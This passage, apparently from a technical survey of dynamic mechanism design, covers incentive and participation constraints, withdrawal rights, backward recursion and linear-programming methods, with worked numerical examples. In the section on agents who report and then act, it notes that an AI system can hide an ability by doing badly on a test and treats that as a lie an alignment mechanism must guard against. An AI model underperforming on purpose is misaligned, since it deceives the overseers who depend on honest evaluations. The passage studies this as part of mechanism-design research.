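Bayesian constraints are the easiest to satisfy, but the designer has to know what agents believe and control what they find out. Ex post constraints make sense when reports might leak or when the designer is unsure of the agents' beliefs. In the two-unit auction described earlier, they lowered the maximum revenue by only about half a per cent. Dominant-strategy constraints also protect against agents who behave unpredictably. However, Wang and Zheng cite a 2021 result by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that satisfying these constraints in a sequential mechanism can take exponentially more communication than satisfying ex post constraints.

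### Revealing signals gradually

Agents sometimes reveal their signals a little at a time, as bidders do when the price in an auction rises or falls. In *Sense and Suspense*, Celik (2013) asks when a designer can arrange this without changing the decisions of a Bayesian mechanism. Agents in the model have independent types, care only about their own type and the outcome, and can make and receive payments. Celik also assumes *single crossing*, which in an auction means that higher types gain more from a better chance of winning. The journal version, *Implementation by Gradual Revelation* (2015), states the same conditions.

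One approach is to make truth-telling a dominant strategy, so that it remains optimal whatever agents learn from earlier reports. Celik proves that the designer can do this without changing any type's expected payment if and only if the decision rule is *ex post monotone*. In an auction, this means that a higher type never has a smaller chance of winning than a lower type, whatever the other agents' types.

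The seller can use this result to repair the menu for Ann and Bea, which failed when Bea heard Ann's report. Under that menu, Bea always got an item if she valued it at 6, but if she valued it at 2, she got one only when Ann reported "low". That rule is ex post monotone, so suitable payments exist. The seller can charge Bea 2 for an item if Ann reported "low" and 6 if Ann reported "high". Bea then has no reason to lie or stay out after either report, and she still pays 4 on average if she is a high type and 1 if she is a low type.

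Single crossing and monotonicity also ensure that if no type wants to imitate a neighbouring type, no type wants to imitate a more distant one. With ten types, this leaves 18 truth-telling constraints at each information set instead of 90.

The drawback of dominance is that total payments usually vary with the reports. Celik's method turns a first-price auction into a second-price auction, which has the same average revenue but a higher variance. A seller may be able to absorb the variation, but a group deciding on a public good may have nobody to cover a shortfall.

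Celik shows that ex post monotonicity is also enough when payments must balance, whatever sequence the designer wants information to emerge in. The payments then depend on agents' earlier disclosures as well as their final reports. In one example, two bidders have values between 0 and 1. Each first announces "high" or "low", choosing "high" with probability equal to her value, and later reports her value exactly. The higher bidder wins and pays the seller half her value, as in a first-price auction.

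If both announced "high", the winner also pays her rival a sixth of the difference between the cubes of their values. With values of 0.8 and 0.4, she pays the seller 0.40 and her rival about 0.07. Such payments between the bidders keep them honest in their final reports. They also leave each bidder indifferent between the two announcements, so she is willing to randomise.

Ex post monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. If single crossing also holds for lotteries, the necessary and sufficient condition is that the decision rule is monotone at every stage of the disclosure. This means that if two types are both consistent with what an agent has disclosed so far, the higher type must have at least as good a chance of winning as the lower one, given what the other agents have disclosed.

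Celik illustrates this with two bidders whose values are 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A bidder with a value of 3 gets the item only if her rival's value is 2. A bidder with a value of 2 has a 1/2 chance of getting it if her rival's value is 1, and no chance otherwise. Before either bidder discloses anything, bidders with values of 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 0, 1/6 and 1/3 of getting the item, respectively. These chances rise with value, as truth-telling requires.

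Suppose that a bidder learns that her rival's value is 1 before she has reported anything herself. She then has a half chance of winning if she reports 2 and no chance if she reports 3. To stop a bidder with a value of 3 from reporting 2, the designer must charge at least 1.50 more for a report of 2 than for a report of 3. But a bidder with a value of 2 will report truthfully only if the difference is at most 1, so no payments can satisfy both constraints. The designer can avoid the problem by having bidders with values of 2 and 3 make different announcements before they learn anything about their rivals. A bidder with a value of 1 can make either announcement.

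A bidder with a value of 3 might make the announcement meant for a value of 2. If she later reports her true value, it will contradict her announcement, so the designer must decide in advance how to treat her in that case. Celik's mechanism treats her as the type she would most like to imitate among those consistent with her announcement, which here is a value of 2. This ensures that she does not gain from the original lie.

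### Agents who report and then act

Many mechanisms ask agents to do something after they report, and *obedience* means taking the action that the designer recommends.

Suppose that a government advises farmers on what to plant. Each farmer knows whether her field is wet or dry and reports it, and the government recommends rice for a wet field and wheat for a dry one. Planting the wrong crop costs a farmer 2. The government pays a subsidy of 4 to anyone who reports a wet field and 3 to anyone who reports a dry one, and it cannot see what they plant. A farmer with a dry field has these options:

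| Report | Plants what the government recommends | Plants the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| "Wet" | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 |

She gains nothing if she only lies or only disobeys, but she gains 1 if she does both by reporting a wet field and then planting wheat anyway.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) rules out such combinations with a single inequality, which requires that being honest and obedient give the agent at least as high a payoff as any false report combined with any way of choosing actions afterwards. The paper models AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know, and it allows the agent to receive another private signal between reporting and acting.

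The designer can check this in two steps. First, after an honest report, the recommended action must be the agent's best choice given what she has learned by then. Second, reporting honestly must be at least as good for her as any lie, assuming she follows the lie with whatever actions suit her best. For the consultant's client, who had seven possible deviations for each signal, this leaves only three checks per signal, one for obeying each of the two recommendations and one for the false report.

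Bergemann and colleagues also give a test for whether any system of rewards could support a given plan. The test passes the actions meant for several signals around in a circle, so that each signal gets the next one's action. If this raises the agent's total payoff before rewards, no rewards can support the plan, because they cancel out around the circle. The plan for Celik's bidders fails a test of this kind when the rival's value is 1, since moving the half chance of winning from a bidder with a value of 2 to one with a value of 3 raises its worth from 1 to 1.50.

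If the designer can see what agents do, a penalty can enforce obedience. The consultant knows what he recommended and sees whether the client buys, so Wei and Anastasopoulos assume a penalty large enough that the client always obeys. Only the constraints on reports then remain. The government could likewise fine farmers who ignore its recommendations. If it inspects one field in four, the fine must be at least 4 to cancel the gain of 1. If it cannot inspect any fields, it must pay the same subsidy for both reports.

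*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, October 2026 version) extends the model to agents whose private information changes over time. The framework also covers people and firms in similar positions. In each period the agent learns her type and reports it, and the mechanism responds with a set of permitted actions and a recommended plan. She then receives another private signal and acts. The designer may be unable to see the action, and can base rewards only on public outcomes, such as inspection results.

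In both models, an agent may be unable to make some false reports convincingly. An AI system can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. The designer therefore needs constraints only against lies an agent could tell convincingly. Dropping the other constraints does not always help the designer. For example, a buyer who can hide a high value but cannot fake one can still claim a low value, which is the lie that limited the seller's revenue in the original menu.

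Tian's definition of incentive compatibility requires obedience only after an honest report. The designer must still specify recommendations, permitted actions and rewards for every report, because an agent who lies receives the ones meant for the type she claims to be. But the designer need not give her a reason to follow those recommendations. To calculate her payoff from lying, the analyst works out what she would do given her true type and her true later signal. An analyst who assumed that a farmer with a dry field would plant rice after reporting a wet one would calculate that payoff as 2 instead of 4, and wrongly conclude that the subsidies gave her no reason to lie.

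Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting and reduces incentive compatibility to three conditions that must hold in every period. First, the agent must be willing to obey after an honest report. Second, she must prefer honesty to every lie she could support, even if she acts in her own interest after lying. Third, *promise consistency* requires the future payoffs used to motivate her to match what she will get by staying honest and obedient. If she reports and acts only once, there are no future payoffs to promise, so only the first two conditions apply. The designer must still list every type she might be, with its payoffs, abilities and beliefs.

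Actions also limit how much history a designer can hide. An agent must see her recommendation to follow it, and it may reveal what earlier agents reported. In the consultant example, a second client who reports a bad signal and hears "do not buy" can infer that the first client's report was also bad. She is willing to obey because not buying is right 90 per cent of the time. If she hears "buy", she can infer that the first report was good. The two signals then cancel out, so she is indifferent about buying and her obedience constraint binds.

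## Writing the participation constraints

A mechanism that makes agents honest and obedient must also make them willing to join. An agent's willingness depends on what she knows while she can still refuse. She may decide before she sees her signal (*ex ante*) or after she sees it but before she knows the outcome (*interim*). She may also keep a right to leave once she knows the outcome (*ex post*).

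As before, u(s, h) is her payoff from honestly reporting signal s at history h. Let o(s, h) be her payoff from staying out, and let p(s) be the probability of signal s. In the ex post case, h also includes anything else that affects the outcome, such as later reports or a lottery draw. The constraints are:

- Ex ante: Σ p(s) Σ b(h) · [u(s, h) − o(s, h)] ≥ 0
- Interim: Σ b(h) · [u(s, h) − o(s, h)] ≥ 0 for every signal s
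- Ex post: u(s, h) − o(s, h) ≥ 0 for every signal s and every history h that can occur

The interim constraint averages over histories, and the ex ante constraint averages over both histories and signals. So if the outside option is the same at every stage, a mechanism that satisfies the ex post constraint also satisfies the other two.

Suppose a seller can make an item for free, and a buyer will value it at 4 or 10 with equal probability. If the buyer has to join before she learns her value, she will accept a fee of 7, her average value, and the seller earns 7. If she joins after learning her value, the seller can charge 4 and always sell, or charge 10 and sell half the time. The seller does better by charging 10, earning 5 on average.

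Under the fee of 7, a buyer who turns out to value the item at 4 loses 3. If she can return it for a refund, she will, and the seller collects 7 only half the time, or 3.50 on average. The seller then does better by charging 10, which earns 5 on average.

No other contract earns the seller 7, the buyer's full average value, if the buyer can always leave. Collecting 7 would leave her with an average gain of zero. Since she can leave rather than take a loss, her gain would have to be zero in both cases, so she would pay 4 when her value is 4 and 10 when it is 10. But then she would report 4 every time to pay the lower price.

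A right to leave also makes lying more attractive, because an agent can misreport and walk away if the lie turns out badly. Heumann (2020), in *Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint*, includes this possibility in the constraints. The problem arises even with the first menu in this report, where a buyer who valued the item at 6 gained 2 whether she bought it for 4 or paid 1 for a half chance of getting it. If she can reclaim her 1 after losing the draw, the half chance is worth (6 − 1)/2 = 2.50 to her, so she lies. The seller can fix this by charging for the half chance only if she wins, at a price of 2. Lying then gains her 2 again, and the seller still collects 1 on average from the low type.

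How much the right to leave helps an agent depends on what she knows when it expires. If the buyer must decide whether to return the item while it is still in a sealed box, she has learned nothing and will again pay 7. Heumann calls a participation constraint imposed at this point a *posterior* constraint and argues that it is too weak to describe consumer laws that let buyers inspect what they have bought.

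### Setting a fee that does not depend on the report

A fee that an agent pays whatever she reports cancels out of her truth-telling constraint, because it lowers her payoff from honesty and from every lie by the same amount. The designer can therefore first find rules that make honesty optimal and then raise the fee until the participation constraint binds. Let v be the agent's payoff before the fee and o her payoff from staying out. If she joins before seeing her signal, the highest possible fee is the average of v − o over all signals and histories. If she joins after seeing it, and the designer wants every type to join, the highest fee is the lowest expected value of v − o across types.

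In the first menu, the high type gains 2 and the low type gains 0. If the buyer joins before she learns her value, the seller can add an entry fee of 1, which raises average revenue from 2.50 to 3.50 and does not change her incentive to report truthfully. If she already knows her value, the low type will refuse any fee.

The entry fee also changes which menu is best. A seller who can recover the high type's surplus in advance has no reason to make the cheap option worse, and should give everyone the item and charge 4 up front, the average of 6 and 2. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) explain the general intuition in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*. When the buyer signs, she and the seller are equally uncertain about anything she has yet to learn, so she earns a surplus only from what she already knows privately. This requires that the seller can commit to the contract and that the buyer cannot leave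 it later.

The fee can depend on anything that the agent's own report does not affect. In Wei and Anastasopoulos's model, the consultant's fee varies with what everyone has seen earlier clients do. But if an agent can get the fee back by leaving after she reports, the fee no longer cancels when she compares possible reports, because she pays it after some reports and not others.

### Outside options that depend on history

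When agents report in turn, an agent who stays out may still learn from the agents before her. In Wei and Anastasopoulos's model, clients decide whether to join before they see their own signals, and a client who refuses can still use the record of earlier choices.

Suppose each signal is right 75 per cent of the time, and the first two clients simply followed their own signals. If one bought the product and the other did not, their choices cancel out, and a third client who stays out will be right 75 per cent of the time. If both bought, the product is good with probability 0.9, so she will buy regardless of her own signal and be right 90 per cent of the time. The consultant can charge her at most the improvement he offers over these figures, so his maximum fee changes with the history.

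The designer's rules also affect these outside options. Suppose the consultant had told each of the first two clients to buy after every good report and after one bad report in four. Two purchases would then be weaker evidence, and a third client who relied on them would be right only about 78 per cent of the time. This would make her easier to recruit. But the first client would be harder to recruit, because she would be right 69 per cent of the time by following this advice and 75 per cent on her own, so the consultant would have to pay her to join.

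### When a refusal reveals something

An agent's refusal to participate can reveal her signal only if she has seen it before deciding. Celik and Peters (2011) show in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that a designer may be able to exploit this by offering a mechanism that some types are meant to reject.

In their example, two firms can form a cartel. If either refuses, they compete by choosing their outputs simultaneously. In units chosen to avoid small decimals, the market price is 100 minus total output. Firm 1's cost is 70 per unit. Firm 2's is either 65 or 100, with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. If its cost is 100, firm 2 produces nothing.

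If both types of firm 2 are expected to join, firm 1 learns nothing from seeing firm 2 accept. Firm 1 can therefore refuse, compete under its original beliefs, and earn an expected profit of 147.45. Any cartel agreement that everyone accepts must give firm 1 at least that much.

Now suppose only the low-cost type of firm 2 accepts. The firms decide at the same time and then see each other's decisions, so firm 1 learns its rival's cost even if it refuses. It then earns 225 against a high-cost rival and 69.44 against a low-cost one, or 147.22 on average. Firm 1 is worse off with better information because its rival knows that it has the information. A low-cost firm 2 produces 13.3 units when firm 1 knows its cost and 11.4 when firm 1 is unsure.

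The designer can make firm 2 behave this way by proposing that firm 1 shut down, firm 2 produce 17.5 units, and firm 2 pay firm 1 69.44. A low-cost firm 2 accepts because it keeps 236.81, compared with 100 if it refuses. A high-cost firm 2 would lose money under the agreement, so it refuses and leaves the market to firm 1. Firm 1 is willing to accept because it gets 147.22 on average whether it accepts or refuses.

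A truthful direct mechanism that both firms always join cannot reproduce this outcome, because firm 1 would refuse it and earn 147.45. The difference is tiny here. Even if the designer has firm 2 reveal its cost only partially, firm 1's expected profit from refusing is still 146.88. But the example shows that an analyst who assumes everyone participates can miss outcomes when the outside option is itself a game.

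Celik and Peters also show that the assumption is harmless if each agent's payoff from refusing is unique and no way of revealing information about the others could lower it on average. The cartel example meets this condition when the probability that firm 2 has a low cost is at least 0.8. Their analysis assumes that agents' types are independent, that everyone sees who refused, and that a single refusal cancels the whole agreement. If the agreement could still bind those who accepted, it could require them to flood the market, and a firm that refused would earn nothing regardless of what anyone believed.

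To write a participation constraint in such a setting, the analyst must specify what the others will believe about an agent who refuses, what she will learn from their decisions, and how everyone will then play. Bayes' rule determines the others' beliefs about her if some types refuse in equilibrium, but the analyst has to choose those beliefs if every type is supposed to accept.

That choice can change the constraint. If firm 1 keeps its original beliefs after an unexpected refusal, a low-cost firm 2 earns 131 by refusing. If firm 1 instead concludes that its rival has a high cost, it produces more, and the low-cost firm 2 earns only 100. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows either belief, so a mechanism may look feasible only because the analyst has assumed that others will respond to a refusal with the beliefs that most reduce the refuser's payoff.

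Game theorists have proposed various tests of which beliefs are plausible. In Correia-da-Silva's *Self-rejecting mechanisms* (2020), the mediator instead occasionally rejects the agreement, with a small probability that depends on the agents' reports. The agents cannot tell whether the mediator or one of them rejected it. Because rejections now happen in equilibrium, the mediator can shape what agents believe after a rejection and make refusing less attractive. However, the agreement sometimes fails when everyone wanted it.

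### Rights to withdraw from a contract

European Union law gives consumers two weeks to withdraw from an online purchase and get their money back. In *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, Krähmer and Strausz (2014) study how this right affects a monopolist who signs up buyers early. When a buyer signs, she knows only how likely she is to value the item highly, and she learns her actual value later. Without a withdrawal right, the seller gains from screening buyers at signing with a menu of up-front fees and later prices.

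When the buyer can withdraw after learning her value, Krähmer and Strausz find that the seller cannot do better than a single posted price. Suppose a contract charges an upfront fee for the option to buy later at a set price. If the buyer's value turns out to equal that price, she gains nothing from buying, so she would withdraw to avoid losing the fee. The seller therefore cannot charge one.

This makes a menu pointless. Everyone prefers a lower price, so the seller would have to pay buyers to choose a higher one. Those buyers must end up at least as well off as at the lower price, but they buy less often, so there is less surplus to share. As long as the lower price covers the seller's cost, the seller earns more by dropping the higher-priced contract.

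One case of Krähmer and Strausz's example, with the numbers scaled up, shows how much the participation constraints matter. The item costs 25 to supply. Half the buyers are pessimists, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The other half are optimists, whose values are distributed like the higher of two draws from the pessimists' distribution.

| Average per buyer | No right to withdraw | Right to withdraw |
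|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | 29.4 | 18.6 |
| Buyer's gain | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Total | 33.6 | 27.0 |

Buyers gain from the right in this case, but the seller loses more, because the single price of about 65 puts off many people who value the item at more than it costs to supply. But total surplus can rise when optimists are almost certain to have high values, and in some cases the seller's new price leaves even the buyers worse off.

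The result still holds if the refund is slightly less than full or if the buyer pays small return costs. A single price is still the best contract as long as the deposit the seller can keep is no larger than the pessimists' expected gain at that price, which is about 6 here. If the seller can keep 34 or more, the right to withdraw makes no difference.

Krähmer and Strausz assume that every value is possible for every type of buyer and that the seller has no control over what buyers learn. Their argument about fees and prices needs no further condition on how values are distributed, but it does not cover lotteries. To rule out a gain from lotteries, they also need a condition on how the distributions of different types compare.

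A lottery can help when those conditions fail. Suppose an item is free to make and 40 per cent of buyers know that they value it at 4. The other 60 per cent know only that their value will be 6 or 10, with equal probability. The best single price is 4, which earns 4 per buyer.

The seller can instead ask buyers to choose, before they learn any more, between the item at a price of 6 and a half chance of getting it at a price of 4, paid only if they win. A buyer in the larger group values the item at 8 on average and expects to gain 2 from either option, so she is willing to choose the price of 6. The others take the half chance. The seller earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.40, and no buyer ever has a reason to withdraw. If buyers could not withdraw, the seller could charge 8 up front, sell only to the larger group and earn 4.80, so the seller keeps half of the gain from early contracting when buyers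 can withdraw.

Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a sequential contract to beat a posted price. They fully characterise the best sequential contract for two initial types whose eventual values can lie anywhere in a range. As in the example, this contract randomises whether the low type gets the item, but not whether the high type does. Their main application is online display advertising, where publishers often cannot charge advertisers up front.

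A seller who controls how the buyer learns can also keep some of the gain. In the example, suppose the buyer starts out knowing nothing, and the seller first lets her find out only whether her value is above 4. The seller can offer the same two options at that point, reveal the rest afterwards, and again earn 4.40. A buyer who turns out to value the item at 6 would have preferred the half chance, but she had to choose before she knew her value.

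Heumann shows that the seller does best by revealing the buyer's value gradually from below, asking her at each step whether it is higher still. A buyer who understates her value must then do so before she knows exactly what it is. Heumann assumes that the buyer has no private information at the start and that the seller fully controls what she learns until she decides whether to leave. Even so, the right to leave gives her a surplus, which averages 1.20 in the example. Without that right, the seller could charge her average value of 6.40 in advance and leave her with no surplus.

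### Agents who choose when to join

A buyer who cannot leave a contract may still be able to wait before signing it. In *Progressive participation*, Bergemann and Strack (2022) study a seller who cannot see when buyers arrive, so a buyer can watch how her value changes and choose when to join. Her outside option is therefore at least as good as joining the same mechanism later.

The expected payoff V(x) of a buyer who joins when her value is x must be at least as high as the discounted payoff she would expect from any plan for joining later. This is a truth-telling constraint about her arrival time. It implies the ordinary participation constraint, because one possible plan is never to join.

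Bergemann and Strack assume that supplying the item costs nothing and that each buyer's value follows a *geometric Brownian motion*, rising and falling by random percentages, with no trend on average. They consider only mechanisms that offer a buyer the same terms whenever she arrives. The best of these is a posted price at which she can buy whenever she likes. If the seller could see buyers arrive, the best mechanism would also be a posted price, but each buyer would have to accept it immediately or never buy.

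Suppose new buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 a year. Values have a volatility of 30 per cent a year, and the interest rate and the rate at which buyers leave the market add up to 9 per cent. A seller who sees buyers arrive charges the equivalent of 50 a year, and half the buyers accept. A seller who does not see them arrive charges only 37.50, but buyers still wait until their values reach 75. A buyer with a value of 50 would gain 12.50 a year by buying at once, but waiting is worth the equivalent of 16.67 a year. Because buyers can wait, this seller earns a quarter less revenue than one who sees them arrive.

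A single price is no longer best if the seller pays a cost each time the buyer uses the item. In a numerical example of this case, Bergemann and Strack find that the seller should offer a menu in which a higher up-front payment buys a lower price for later use. They leave open whether the seller could do better by changing the terms over time, for instance by holding occasional sales.

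## Solving for the mechanism from the last decision back

After writing down the constraints, a designer must find the best rules that satisfy them, and searching every possible mechanism at once is rarely practical. *Backward recursion* splits the problem into single decisions. The designer solves the last decision first, works out its value, and uses that value to solve the decision before it. This means working back from the last agent to the first and, within each agent's turn, from her final action to her decision to join.

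### Within one agent's turn

The farmers report a wet or a dry field in return for a subsidy. The government cannot see what they plant, so at the last step each farmer plants what suits her field, whatever she has reported. Her report therefore affects her payoff only through the subsidy, and both reports must earn the same subsidy if she is to report truthfully. Joining is worth that subsidy to her, so if the application form takes time she values at 1, the subsidy must be at least 1.

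The order matters because the value of each decision depends on the one made after it. Suppose the government keeps the original subsidies of 4 for "wet" and 3 for "dry", and the form costs 3.50. A farmer with a dry field will join, lie and collect 4. An analyst who started with participation and assumed honesty would value joining at 3, less than the form costs, and wrongly predict that the farmer stays out.

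Wei and Anastasopoulos apply the same steps to the consultant's clients. Based on the public record, a client assigns probability b(w, m) to the product's true quality being w and the earlier reports being m. If the quality is w, she gets signal y with probability Q(y|w).

The last step is her action. If she has joined, the penalty ensures that she follows the recommendation. If she has refused, she makes the choice more likely to be right given her signal and the public record. Let g(w|y) be the probability that this choice is right when the quality is w.

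The step before is her report. Let f(w|m, y) be the probability that the consultant recommends the right choice after earlier reports m and her report y. Putting this model's payoffs into the general truth-telling inequality gives, for each signal y and the opposite signal y′,

Σ b(w, m) · Q(y|w) · [f(w|m, y) − f(w|m, y′)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over w and m. The analyst can then turn to her decision to join, which she makes before seeing her signal. The largest fee she will accept is

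F = Σ b(w, m) · Q(y|w) · [f(w|m, y) − g(w|y)]

where the sum now runs over y as well. A consultant who wants the most profit charges exactly F. The fee is then no longer a separate unknown, because the client's belief and the rule for turning reports into recommendations determine it.

### From the last agent to the first

Suppose a seller has one item and three buyers arrive in turn. Each buyer values the item at 6 or 4 with equal probability, independently of the others, and leaves for good if she does not buy. A menu is again equivalent to choosing randomly between posted prices, so the seller only has to compare prices of 4 and 6.

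With the last buyer, a price of 4 always sells and earns 4, while a price of 6 sells half the time and earns 3 on average. An item still unsold at that point is therefore worth 4 to the seller, who gives up that amount by selling to the second buyer.

| Buyer | Value of keeping the item | Total from a price of 4 | Total from a price of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 3 + 4/2 = 5 |
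| First | 5 | 4 | 3 + 5/2 = 5.50 |

The seller should charge the first two buyers 6 and the third 4, which earns 5.50 on average. A seller who considered only the current buyer would charge the first one 4 and earn 4.

The general form of this calculation is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V_t(z) = max { F(z, θ) + E[V_{t+1}(z′)] }, over all rules θ in S(z)

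The *state* z is whatever from the past still matters at agent t's turn. In the example, it is whether the item is still unsold. For each turn, the designer chooses a rule θ from S(z), the set of rules that satisfy the truth-telling constraints. F(z, θ) is the most the designer can collect while the agent is willing to join, and z′ is the state that the next agent will face. After the last agent there is nothing left to earn, so V_{T+1} is zero.

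The calculation is manageable when the state is simple, such as a stock of goods. In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), a designer serves agents one at a time, each with a private demand, and the state is the remaining budget. For each agent and each budget on a grid, finding the best truthful rule is equivalent to finding the longest path through a graph built from the possible allocations.

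### Beliefs run forward and values run backward

The consultant's problem is harder because his clients do not see earlier reports. The second client's truth-telling constraint depends on her belief about the first client's report, which depends on the rule the consultant used for the first client. But choosing that rule requires knowing how it will affect later fees, which depend on later clients' beliefs. Wei and Anastasopoulos's original optimisation problem has this circularity, since the rules determine beliefs that in turn determine which rules are feasible.

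The designer can avoid the difficulty by making the belief part of the state. The recursion then gives the best rule for every belief the last client might hold, then for every belief the client before her might hold, and so on. The designer finds out which beliefs actually arise only at the end, by starting from the known initial belief and applying the chosen rules in order.

This works only if the analyst can calculate the next belief from the current one without knowing the rest of the plan. A single recommendation is not enough for that calculation. Suppose the first client reports a good signal, and the consultant tells her to buy. Under the earlier rule, the second client believes with probability 0.8 that the report was good. If the consultant would have said "buy" after any report, the second client puts the probability at 0.5. The recommendation is the same in both cases, but the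 second client's belief depends on what the consultant would have said after a report he didn't receive.

Wei and Anastasopoulos therefore treat the whole rule from private reports to recommendations as the consultant's choice for the turn. They call this rule a *partial strategy*, an idea they take from decentralised control theory. Once the rule is fixed, the next public belief depends on the current public belief, the rule and the client's visible action, but not on how the consultant came to choose the rule or what he would have chosen after a different public record.

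The problem is then a *Markov decision process*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and choice. Wei and Anastasopoulos prove that its solution also solves the original problem. They extend the result to an infinite sequence of clients when the consultant discounts later fees. The best rule then depends on the public belief but not on the date.

### Choosing what to keep track of

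The simplest state to define is the full record of reports, but 20 reports that can each be good or bad form 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and a belief over them assigns a probability to each.

Wei and Anastasopoulos replace the record with a count n, the number of good reports minus the number of bad ones. If each signal is right 75 per cent of the time, each good report triples the odds that the product is good, and each bad one divides them by 3. The odds are therefore 3^n to 1, whatever order the reports came in. After 20 reports, n must be an even number between −20 and 20, so it can take only 21 values.

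The consultant loses nothing by ignoring the order of reports, although he could still make his recommendations depend on it. Suppose he tells the third client to buy if the earlier reports were good then bad, and not to buy if they were bad then good. If the two sequences are equally likely given the public record, he can instead toss a coin to choose the recommendation after either one. The product is equally likely to be good after either sequence, so the third client is just as likely to decide correctly, and later clients can infer the same things about the count.

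Wei and Anastasopoulos prove that this kind of averaging always preserves the truth-telling constraints, the fee, and the probabilities of later public beliefs about the count. This relies on all signals being equally accurate. If some clients were better informed, a plain count would give their reports too little weight.

The count has few possible values, but the clients do not know which is correct, so the state in the Bellman equation is the public belief over the count, a list of up to 41 probabilities for 20 reports. The consultant chooses a further 82 probabilities, one for each combination of a count and a new report. Even if the analyst rounds beliefs to the nearest tenth and uses only the 21 counts possible after 20 reports, about 30 million beliefs remain. Wei and Anastasopoulos judge the calculation "prohibitive" for all but short sequences, and instead study a simpler mechanism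 that is profitable but not optimal.

When the designer will meet the same agent again, a useful state is the *promised utility*, the total payoff the agent can expect from now on. Suppose a manager can lend an employee a machine on each of two days, at a cost of 3 a day. Using it is worth 6 or 2 to her, with equal probability each day, and the manager cannot charge her. On the second day she would always claim the higher value, so the manager can only lend the machine with the same probability whatever she reports. By choosing that probability, he can promise her any expected payoff from 0 to 4 for the second day.

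On the first day, the manager lends the machine if she reports 6 and keeps it if she reports 2. If she reports 6, he promises her 2 for the next day, which means lending the machine half the time. If she reports 2, he promises her 4, which means lending it for certain. If her true value is 2, she gets 4 by being honest and 2 + 2 = 4 by lying, so the truth-telling constraint binds. If it is 6, she gets 8 by being honest and 4 by lying.

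The value of use minus the cost averages 1.50 on the first day and 0.75 on the second, or 2.25 in total. Lending the machine on both days regardless of her reports would give only 2.

On the second day, the manager needs to remember only the promise. Over many days, different sequences of reports can lead to the same promise, and he can treat them alike from then on. He also needs a *promise-keeping* constraint, which requires that what she gets today plus what he promises her for later equal, on average, what he promised before. Here she starts with an expected payoff of 6, and the two cases deliver 8 and 4.

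Economists developed this method for long-term contracts. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that when an employer and a worker deal with each other forever, the best contract takes the same form in every period, with the worker's promised utility as the state variable. The analyst can then solve a one-period problem instead of an infinite one. Edward Green (1987) applied the approach to people who insure one another against income changes that only the earner can see. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information*, studied a similar problem with one lender and one borrower.

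In some problems, the state must include both the agent's promised payoff and what the agent already believes. In *Contracting over persistent information* (2020), for example, a principal rewards an agent with information, so the more the principal has disclosed, the harder it is to reward the agent later.

### Solving a small problem as a linear program

When there are finitely many signals, actions and periods, the designer can often skip the recursion and solve for the whole mechanism at once as a *linear program*. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities on other weighted sums of them, and computers solve even large ones efficiently. Truth-telling and participation constraints have this form if the designer may randomise, because expected payoffs are then weighted sums of the unknown probabilities and payments.

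With several periods, the probability of a sequence of decisions is a product of unknowns, which a linear program cannot contain. For example, if a seller sells today with probability 1/2 and then tomorrow with probability 1/3, both sales happen with probability 1/6. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) avoids such products by making the probability of the whole sequence the unknown. Dividing 1/6 by 1/2 then recovers tomorrow's probability of 1/3.

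Their model has one agent, who observes the state of the world in each period and reports it to a designer, whose actions affect what happens next. They give the example of a company that sets a research group's pay and staffing from its annual reports. The program has these parts:

- **Unknowns:** the probability x(h, s, a) that history h occurs, the agent then reports s and the designer takes action a, along with the payment at each history, multiplied by the probability of reaching it.
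- **Objective:** the sum of the designer's payoffs from each action, multiplied by x(h, s, a), plus the payments.
- **Flow constraints:** the probabilities of the actions at each history must add up to the probability of reaching it.
- **Truth-telling constraints:** one inequality for each history, true state and false report.
- **Participation constraints:** the agent's expected future payoff must be at least zero at every history if she can leave at any time, or only at the start if she cannot.

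An agent who reports repeatedly can combine lies, but Zhang and Conitzer prove that the designer has to rule out only single lies followed by honesty. In their model, an agent's prospects depend on her current state and her record of reports and actions, so an agent who has already lied faces the same choice as an honest agent with the same state and record. This argument requires the program to make honesty optimal even after records that only a liar could produce.

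The shortcut fails if a buyer's future values depend on her whole past. After a lie, her expectations may differ from those of every honest buyer with the same record, and two lies together may benefit her when neither would alone. Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, handle this with a backward recursion inside the truth-telling constraints. The recursion starts from the last day and works out the most a buyer could still gain after each combination of true values and false reports. Honesty must then be at least as good as the best plan that begins with a lie.

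### How hard the problem becomes

Papadimitriou and colleagues consider a company that wants to sell a customer one phone now and another in three years. The customer knows what the first phone is worth to her but knows only the probabilities of what the second will be worth. The researchers prove that finding the best mechanism without lotteries is *NP-hard*. This means no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

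The proof starts from a well-known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network such that no two are directly linked. Each point becomes a type of customer. The company wants to offer every type the more profitable of two pairs of prices, but the truth-telling constraints prevent it from doing so for both of two linked types.

If the company can use lotteries, a linear program efficiently finds the best mechanism among those that set both prices from the customer's first report. The program needs to include only the customer's possible values, zero, and a refusal to sell as prices, because the company can replace any price between two possible values with a lottery over those values that has the same average, without losing revenue. Papadimitriou and colleagues extend the method to any number of days and a fixed number of independent bidders. The running time is polynomial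 in the number of types and days, but the number of types usually grows exponentially with the number of days.

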